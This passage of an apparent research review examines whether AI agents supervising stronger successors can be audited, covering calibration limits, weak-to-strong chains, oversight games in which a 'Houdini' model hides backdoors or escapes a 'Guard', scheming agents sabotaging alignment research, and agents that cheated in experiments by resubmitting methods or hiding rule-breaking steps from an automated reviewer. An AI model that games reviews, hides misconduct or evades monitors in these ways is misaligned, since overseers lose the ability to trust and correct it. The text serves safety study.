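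Suppose the company has $m$ verdicts with known answers, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the verdicts are wrong. The calibration error is the average gap between the reviewers' confidence and their accuracy. Wang assumes that this gap changes by no more than $L$ times any change in confidence.

To estimate the calibration error, the company can sort the verdicts by confidence into $B$ bins. Wide bins hide changes in the gap within each bin, which causes an error of up to about $L/B$. Narrow bins contain few verdicts, which causes random error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. The best compromise is to make the two about equal, with $B$ near $(L^2m/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, and the remaining error is then about

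$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Wang's main theorem is that, with a random sample, no method can do better than this in the worst case by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. The table gives the limit for 500 verdicts, with $L$ and the constant both set to 1.

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Limit on precision | Limit compared with error rate | Verdicts needed to measure calibration to within half the error rate |
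|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 points | 0.4 times | 200 |
| 5% | 4.6 points | 0.9 times | 3,200 |
| 1% | 2.7 points | 2.7 times | 80,000 |

As reviewers improve, the company can measure their calibration more precisely in percentage points, but less precisely relative to their remaining error rate. This is what Wang means by saying that better models are harder to audit. If the sample is too small, the company can't detect even miscalibration about as large as the reviewers' own error rate. This happens below a threshold near $m\varepsilon=1$, the point at which the company expects to see just one wrong verdict.

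The proof of the limit requires many verdicts with confidence close to the average accuracy, $1-\varepsilon$. It also assumes independent verdicts, a correct answer key and a sample that the company hasn't chosen by confidence. If the company can choose which confidence levels to test, Wang's limit improves to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, or one point in the table's middle row. Knowing more about the shape of the gap would also improve it.

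Some of Wang's practical conclusions go further than the theorem. Wang concludes that typical gains on seven of eleven benchmarks are too small to verify, but only after setting the unknown constant to 1. Several of those benchmarks, such as the science questions in GPQA Diamond, report accuracy, which takes fewer examples to measure than calibration does.

Another of Wang's theorems shows that, even when errors are not rare, no amount of unlabelled data can show whether a system is calibrated, because a calibrated system and a badly miscalibrated one could produce the same outputs and confidence ratings. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement avoid this limit only by assuming something about how judges' errors are related.

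### Using several substitutes together

The company could reply that substitutes that fail in different ways might together put limits on the reviewers' true detection rate, even if no single substitute is right.

Suppose reviewers catch 85% of errors that colleagues plant by hand and 55% of errors that a red team hides as well as it can. If natural errors are at least as hard to find as the hand-planted ones and no harder than the red team's, reviewers catch between 55% and 85% of them. With 50 errors of each kind, sampling uncertainty widens that range to about 41% to 95%. That would be good enough for a company that needed to catch 40% of errors, but not for one that needed to catch 80%.

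This is a good reply if some substitutes overestimate and others underestimate, because averaging several overestimates only gives another overestimate. Most of the substitutes here probably overestimate how checkable a task is, because they leave out errors that people can't recognize at all. Experts can judge the proxy tasks, experimenters can think of the planted errors, and somebody eventually found the errors behind the retractions. Only the red team's errors are designed to give a low estimate, and that estimate is a safe lower limit only if the red team hides errors at least as well as the producer does.

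A shared weakness can also make the substitutes' agreement misleading. If each of three substitutes has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and they fail independently, all three will fail less than 1% of the time. If half of each one's risk comes from a single shared assumption, all three will fail about 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem for safety evidence in general. They add that groups of results can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, and that a new ability in the AI system can invalidate many results at once.

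Different substitutes for an answer key should at least rank checkers in a similar order, but Nguyen and colleagues found mixed results. They tested six models in the same review system on planted errors and on the reception of real papers. GPT-5.5 was best on both, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was third on planted errors and last on reception. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.54, which is weak evidence with only six models. The tests also gave opposite results on whether the review system helps DeepSeek. Compared with a single prompt, the system raised its detection of planted errors from 31% to 56% but lowered its score on reception from 80% to 60%.

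Stronger support would come from tasks that do have a key. The company could hide the key, calculate a range from the substitutes, record it, and then check whether the true detection rate falls inside. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, took a similar approach with a system that answers questions about databases. They revised its confidence score after studying one benchmark, then fixed the new rule and their predictions before generating any answers on a second benchmark. As they had predicted, the new score had a higher AUROC there than the old one, 0.725 compared with 0.566. Another check they had registered in advance missed its target. That failure makes the success more credible, although another model judged which answers were correct.

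To show with 95% confidence that its ranges are right at least 95% of the time, a company would need about 59 such trials on independent tasks, without a single failure. Some of the tasks should be harder than those it used to develop the method. The ranges should also be narrow enough to affect a decision, since a range of 0% to 100% is always right.

Somebody could still judge all of these tasks. The most relevant trials would use questions that had no answer key when the company wrote down its range but acquired one later. This would happen, for example, if someone found scheming_test.py in an analysis that the reviewers had accepted a year earlier.

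## Whether the measurements show that a bootstrapping step has outrun its supervision

A detection rate estimated from substitute tasks describes the agent the company tested. In bootstrapping, a stronger agent soon replaces that one, and the old agent helps people check the new one's work. At some step, these checks may no longer be accurate enough for the decisions that depend on them. The new agent has then outrun its supervision, and the company needs to find this out before it lets that agent check a successor.

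Three studies have examined chains of supervisors. Each used a known answer, the rules of a game or a referee to determine who was right. They therefore show how well some chains work, but not whether a company without such a check would notice a chain failing.

### Chains with known answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model could train a much stronger one. Working at OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

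$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75. It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if the student reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. The share rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students recovered only about 10%.

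On chess puzzles, the PGR was high when the student was slightly larger than its supervisor and low when it was much larger. Burns and colleagues therefore tried bootstrapping through two models of intermediate size, each trained on the previous model's labels. The largest model recovered more of the performance gap this way than in one large step. In early tests, the same procedure helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on people's preferences. On those tasks, the PGR had not fallen as the difference in model size grew, so there was little loss for smaller steps to prevent.

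The chess result is good evidence that several small steps can beat one large one. But the PGR measures what the student learned, not whether the supervisor can check the student's work. Suppose a supervisor who is 60% accurate on yes-or-no questions grades a student who is 75% accurate, and their errors are independent. The supervisor will mark only 55% of the student's answers as right, but it would mark all the answers of an exact copy of itself as right, even though the copy is only 60% accurate.

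Burns and colleagues found a similar problem during training, when students on the language datasets often became less accurate as they learned to imitate their supervisor's mistakes. Using the correct answers to choose when to stop training raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, while using the supervisor's labels raised it by only about five. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, so growing disagreement between an agent and its successor can be a good sign.

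Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a longer chain of chess models and filtered the labels. The first model, with 0.6 billion parameters, proposed moves for chess puzzles. A small network used the model's internal activations to estimate how likely each move was to be right. The next model trained only on the moves rated most likely to be right, and then became the teacher. The table shows how often the last model in the chain, with 14 billion parameters, found the best move listed in the answer key.

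| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | One step from the smallest model | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| With the filter | 44.1% | 48.2% |

Training the same model on an equal number of correct answers gave 40.0%. The imperfect labels did better than the answer key mainly because of the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the puzzles that the filter had chosen for the one-step model but replaced the teacher's moves with the key's, the score was 43.6%, close to the 44.1% with the teacher's own moves.

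The filter had learned from labelled chess puzzles. Such filters also worked on new sets of questions in a familiar format, but did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. A company could use one to supervise a chain only if it had labelled tasks very similar to the real ones. Because the filter checks the teacher's labels, the company also couldn't use it to find out whether the teacher can recognise mistakes in the stronger model's work.

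### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervisors facing an opponent who wants to deceive them. They set language models against each other in four games where a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player 400 points ahead has expected odds of ten to one.

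The researchers then estimated how each rating rises with a model's general ability, as rated by users of Chatbot Arena. From these trends they predicted how often a chain of Guards would succeed against a final Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every step, and each Houdini that loses becomes the trusted Guard for the next step.

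| Game | The Guard's job | Predicted success | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two debaters | 51.7% | A known answer |
| Mafia | Find the hidden member of a group | 13.5% | The rules of the game |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | Program tests and a known backdoor |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% | A third model's ruling |

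The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who flips a coin wins half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

The calculation also shows when small steps help. If $G_j$ and $H_j$ are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings at step $j$, the chance that a chain of $n$ steps succeeds is

$$p=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}.$$

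Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both ratings rise point for point with ability. If a single step covers an ability gap of 400 points, the two have equal ratings and the Guard wins half the time. If two equal steps cover the same gap, the Guard has a 200-point advantage in each and wins both 58% of the time. The success rate falls to 56% with three steps and 52% with four, because each step adds another chance to fail. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Small steps therefore help only if catching a deception is easier than carrying it out for models of similar ability.

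In Backdoor Code, the attackers' ratings rose faster with ability than the inspectors' did. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers. The honest mistakes in mathematics described earlier, by contrast, became harder to catch as producers improved. The backdoors were simple, though, and people would often have found them obvious.

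Engels and colleagues played only single steps, not chains, so the success rates are predictions. They multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, but acknowledge that real steps may not be. An agent that evades its supervisor could help the next one do the same. The models also deceived only because a prompt told them to. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real systems, but the condition under which small steps help doesn't depend on them.

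### A chain without an answer key

A made-up example shows what the company could see without an answer key. At each of four steps, 30% of the new agent's outputs are wrong, and its supervisor accepts 95% of the right ones. The mistakes become harder to spot, so the supervisor catches 90% of them at the first step, 75% at the second, 50% at the third and 25% at the fourth. Two judges with the same acceptance and detection rates check every output separately.

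The last two rows of the table require an answer key for the agent's own outputs. The company can observe everything else.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 69.5% | 74% | 81.5% | 89% |
| Agreement, if judges miss errors independently | 88% | 82% | 78% | 82% |
| Agreement, if judges miss the same errors | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Kappa, if judges miss errors independently | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
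| Kappa, if judges miss the same errors | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Detection of planted errors, same set every time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Detection of planted errors as subtle as the agent's own | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 85% | 72.5% | 60% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4% | 10% | 18% | 25% |

By step 4, a quarter of the accepted work is wrong, yet the acceptance rate has risen to 89%, which looks like an improvement. The rate would have risen just as much if the agent had cut its mistakes from 30% of outputs to 7% and the judges still caught 90% of them. The company can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the agent has improved or the supervision has got worse.

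Raw agreement is also misleading. If the judges' misses are independent, agreement falls for two steps and then rises again, because two judges who usually miss an error usually agree about it. Someone who saw 82% at step 2 and 82% at step 4 might conclude that nothing had changed. If the judges miss exactly the same errors, agreement never changes.

The share of planted errors that judges detect gives the right warning if those errors are as subtle as the agent's own. If the company reuses the set it made for step 1, the score stays at 90% throughout, because the judges are still as good at finding those errors, even though the new agents no longer make them.

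### The case for an alarm

Someone who wants to use these signals as an alarm could argue as follows:

1. Each agent is only slightly more capable than its supervisor, so detection falls gradually.
2. The detection rate on test errors follows the detection rate on the agent's own errors.
3. Judges miss at least partly different errors.
4. The company tests its supervisors on every new agent before relying on their verdicts.

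If all this is true, the company should see detection falling while its supervisors are still good enough for it to stop safely. It needs to choose a minimum detection rate in advance. If that minimum is 60% in the example, the company should continue after step 2 and stop at step 3. With 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error at a detection rate of 75% is about eight percentage points, so the test is precise enough to support that decision.

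The assumption of small steps might fail, because a modest gain in general ability could make one kind of mistake invisible all at once, for example if an agent starts using a statistical method that no reviewer knows. Gradual decline can also escape notice if the company compares each result only with the previous one. If detection falls by five points per step and each test uses 100 errors, each fall is well within the margin of error of about ten points, but after eight steps detection has fallen from 90% to 50%. The company can catch this decline by comparing every result with the fixed minimum, but that comparison can't rule out a sudden drop.

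The assumption that test results carry over is harder to defend, because planted errors can be easier to catch than natural ones. If supervisors catch only half of a set of easy planted errors, they probably catch no more than half of the harder natural ones, and the company has good reason to stop. But supervisors who catch 90% of the planted errors may still miss most of the natural ones, so a high catch rate is a much weaker reason to continue.

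Agreement between judges can be useful even when their errors aren't fully independent. This matters because AI judges share many errors, as do people who consult the same assistant. The acceptance rate of 89% could come from either a better agent or worse supervision. If the judges still caught 90% of the wrong outputs, their kappa would be about 0.5. In the failing chain, it is 0.09 if their misses are independent and about 0.2 if half of each judge's misses come from a shared blind spot, and either value would be a warning. But if the judges miss exactly the same errors, kappa is 0.66, which makes the failing chain look better than one with working supervision.

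Kappa and acceptance together are thus a better alarm than either alone, although this calculation assumes judges still accept 95% of right outputs. If they became more lenient towards both right and wrong outputs, the company would need another way to separate the two effects.

Testing at every step mainly takes money and discipline. The company needs new errors and fresh judges for every agent, and it has to delay using the agent until it has the results. False alarms make this harder. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten steps is about 40%. Managers who have been through an unnecessary delay may be more likely to dismiss the next warning.

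The alarm's greatest weakness is that a company can't be sure its test errors resemble the ones nobody has noticed, even if it pays for smaller steps, more varied judges and more frequent tests.

### Errors that no step reveals

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways automated alignment research could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research. The agents and their human colleagues could fail to find a way to align the next agent, and everyone would know it. Or the research could contain mistakes that nobody detects, leaving the company confident in a false conclusion. Their paper is about the third, which doesn't require any agent to be scheming.

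They expect such mistakes when people judge how much indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, reveals about a very capable agent's behaviour. The volume of AI-written research also leaves people less time to look for errors. In most fields later work exposes errors, but here the company may deploy a misaligned agent before that work is done.

Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement for bootstrapping that a single safety decision doesn't have. If the new agent will help with alignment research, the company must estimate both whether the agent is scheming and whether anyone will be able to assess its research well enough to judge the next agent. For the second estimate, the company has to forecast how checkable the new agent's work will be before seeing much of it.

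A company could catch every mistake in individual pieces of research and still combine their results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent initially has a 20% chance of scheming, and that each paper has a 90% chance of looking reassuring if the agent isn't scheming and a 50% chance if it is. If the papers are independent and all ten are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.07%.

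Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false. If it is false, each paper is equally likely to look reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. After the same ten papers, the chance of scheming is then 2.5%, about 35 times as high as when the theory is assumed true. Further papers based on the theory would hardly lower it. Each paper could pass a perfect check of its methods and stated results, so measuring how well reviewers check individual papers would not reveal an error in the theory.

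### How well people judge research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of this work. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly check whether a metric improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether a proof is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to think about the arguments.

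Carlsmith thinks humanity has "a pretty good track record" of evaluating normal science, and he puts much of alignment research in that category. He is less confident about conceptual research, where experts agree less and progress has been less clear. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest, for instance by studying how AI systems behave on tasks that people can't check. He adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, because the same problems slow the automation of other valuable work.

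The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is partly about why scientists have a good record. If scientists usually judge a result correctly when they first read it, their record supports trusting their verdicts on an agent's research. But if later experiments often have to correct them, the record is weaker support for relying on their verdicts in a decision the company has to make this month. Physicists, for example, abandoned the luminiferous aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905.

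Both views can be right about different parts of the same document. Checking whether the forty-page analysis reports its experiments correctly is normal science, but deciding whether those experiments would expose a dishonest model takes more judgement. A reviewer could confirm every number without considering the file name.

Carlsmith doubts that AI help can make up for every lack of expertise. He thinks it would be hard to help average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. He also says that the possibility of scheming calls for a higher standard of evaluation, because a scheming agent might withhold good research or sabotage it. A reviewer's record with honest colleagues is weaker evidence when the agent might be scheming.

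### Automated researchers on measurable problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on the more measurable kind of alignment research. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and used scores from several public benchmarks to improve the methods. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

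For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems where experienced researchers had contributed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

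One experiment came close to a real bootstrapping step. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on around 2,400 examples, the early version approached the released model's scores on the ten problems. Chen and colleagues point out that those scores don't cover alignment as a whole.

The researchers chose these problems partly because benchmarks could measure success. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating such tasks. The study therefore shows that AI agents can do useful alignment research when somebody else has supplied the test, but not whether people could have recognised the good methods without one.

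Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The cheating shows some of what supervisors would have to catch. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and others hid a rule-breaking step so that their method would pass an automated review. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may miss the same things as the agents it reviews. The 2.4% counts only detected cheating, so the true share could be higher.

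### Rules for stopping

A warning that a step has outrun its supervision is useful only if someone has decided in advance how to respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule based on whether people understand the work. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or code and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The meeting might last 90 minutes and be called on short notice, and the team can't use AI to produce its answers. Every important aspect of the work must have at least one person who can explain it.

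A team that fails must pause every release that depends on the work until it shows that it has fixed the problem. If it fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts generally can't.

If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance of finding one. A company that passes all 17 audits could still have a failure rate as high as about 16%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

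Some indirect evidence suggests that human attention is declining. In open-source AI projects, reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. For code with signs of AI use, the rate fell to 36% of the earlier level. But regular contributors were also submitting far more code, and reviewers may not need to comment as often on routine additions. Comment rates also don't measure how well anyone understood the code.

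In the example of the forty-page analysis, an auditor might ask what the tested model could see during the experiment. A team that had never checked would struggle to answer, and the question might lead someone to the file name. But a team could understand its design, code and results well and still miss the same problem as the auditor. Comprehension audits would therefore detect when supervision is failing because people no longer know what they are approving, but would be less useful when people understand the work and judge it wrongly. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the audits.

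*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators for the wider problem. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people better tools and more time to review, or widen it by producing more work, subtler errors and higher-stakes decisions.

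Their most direct indicator of the gap is a record of defects in AI-generated work. For a random sample of code changes and analyses, a company would record who reviewed each one, what defects people found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. If more defects turn up after review, the gap has probably grown. Another indicator is the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's oversight systems catch in a controlled test. This measures what the systems can do, but people may use them less carefully in everyday work.

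Like the retractions discussed earlier, the defect record includes only errors that somebody eventually finds. Suppose that at each step of the four-step chain, the supervisor catches some share of the errors and later checks catch the same share of those it missed. The share of accepted outputs with a known defect would then be 3.9% at step 1, 7.6% at step 2, 9.2% at step 3 and 6.3% at step 4. The fall at the last step would look like an improvement, even though the true share of wrong outputs rose from 18% to 25%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defect counts depend on later quality checks and recommend reading several indicators together, but they don't say how large a gap should make a company stop.

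A company with some correct answers could use a stricter rule. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a way to choose which labels to trust by setting a limit on the share of wrong ones. They add a margin for sampling error to the measured share and accept the labels only if the total is within the limit. With $n$ checked labels and 95% confidence, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The same calculation could decide whether a bootstrapping step goes ahead. Suppose the company allows at most 10% of accepted outputs to be wrong and obtains correct verdicts on 500 of them at each step. The margin is 5.5 points, so it can continue only if it finds 4.5% or fewer to be wrong. In the example, a typical sample would just pass at step 1, with 4.3% wrong, and clearly fail at step 2, with 10.1% wrong. The company would stop two steps before detection fell to 25%. This requires someone who can give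 correct verdicts on 500 of the new agent's outputs. An engineer could do that for code that has to reproduce a set of numbers, but to decide whether a model is honest, the company would be relying on the same judgement it was trying to test.
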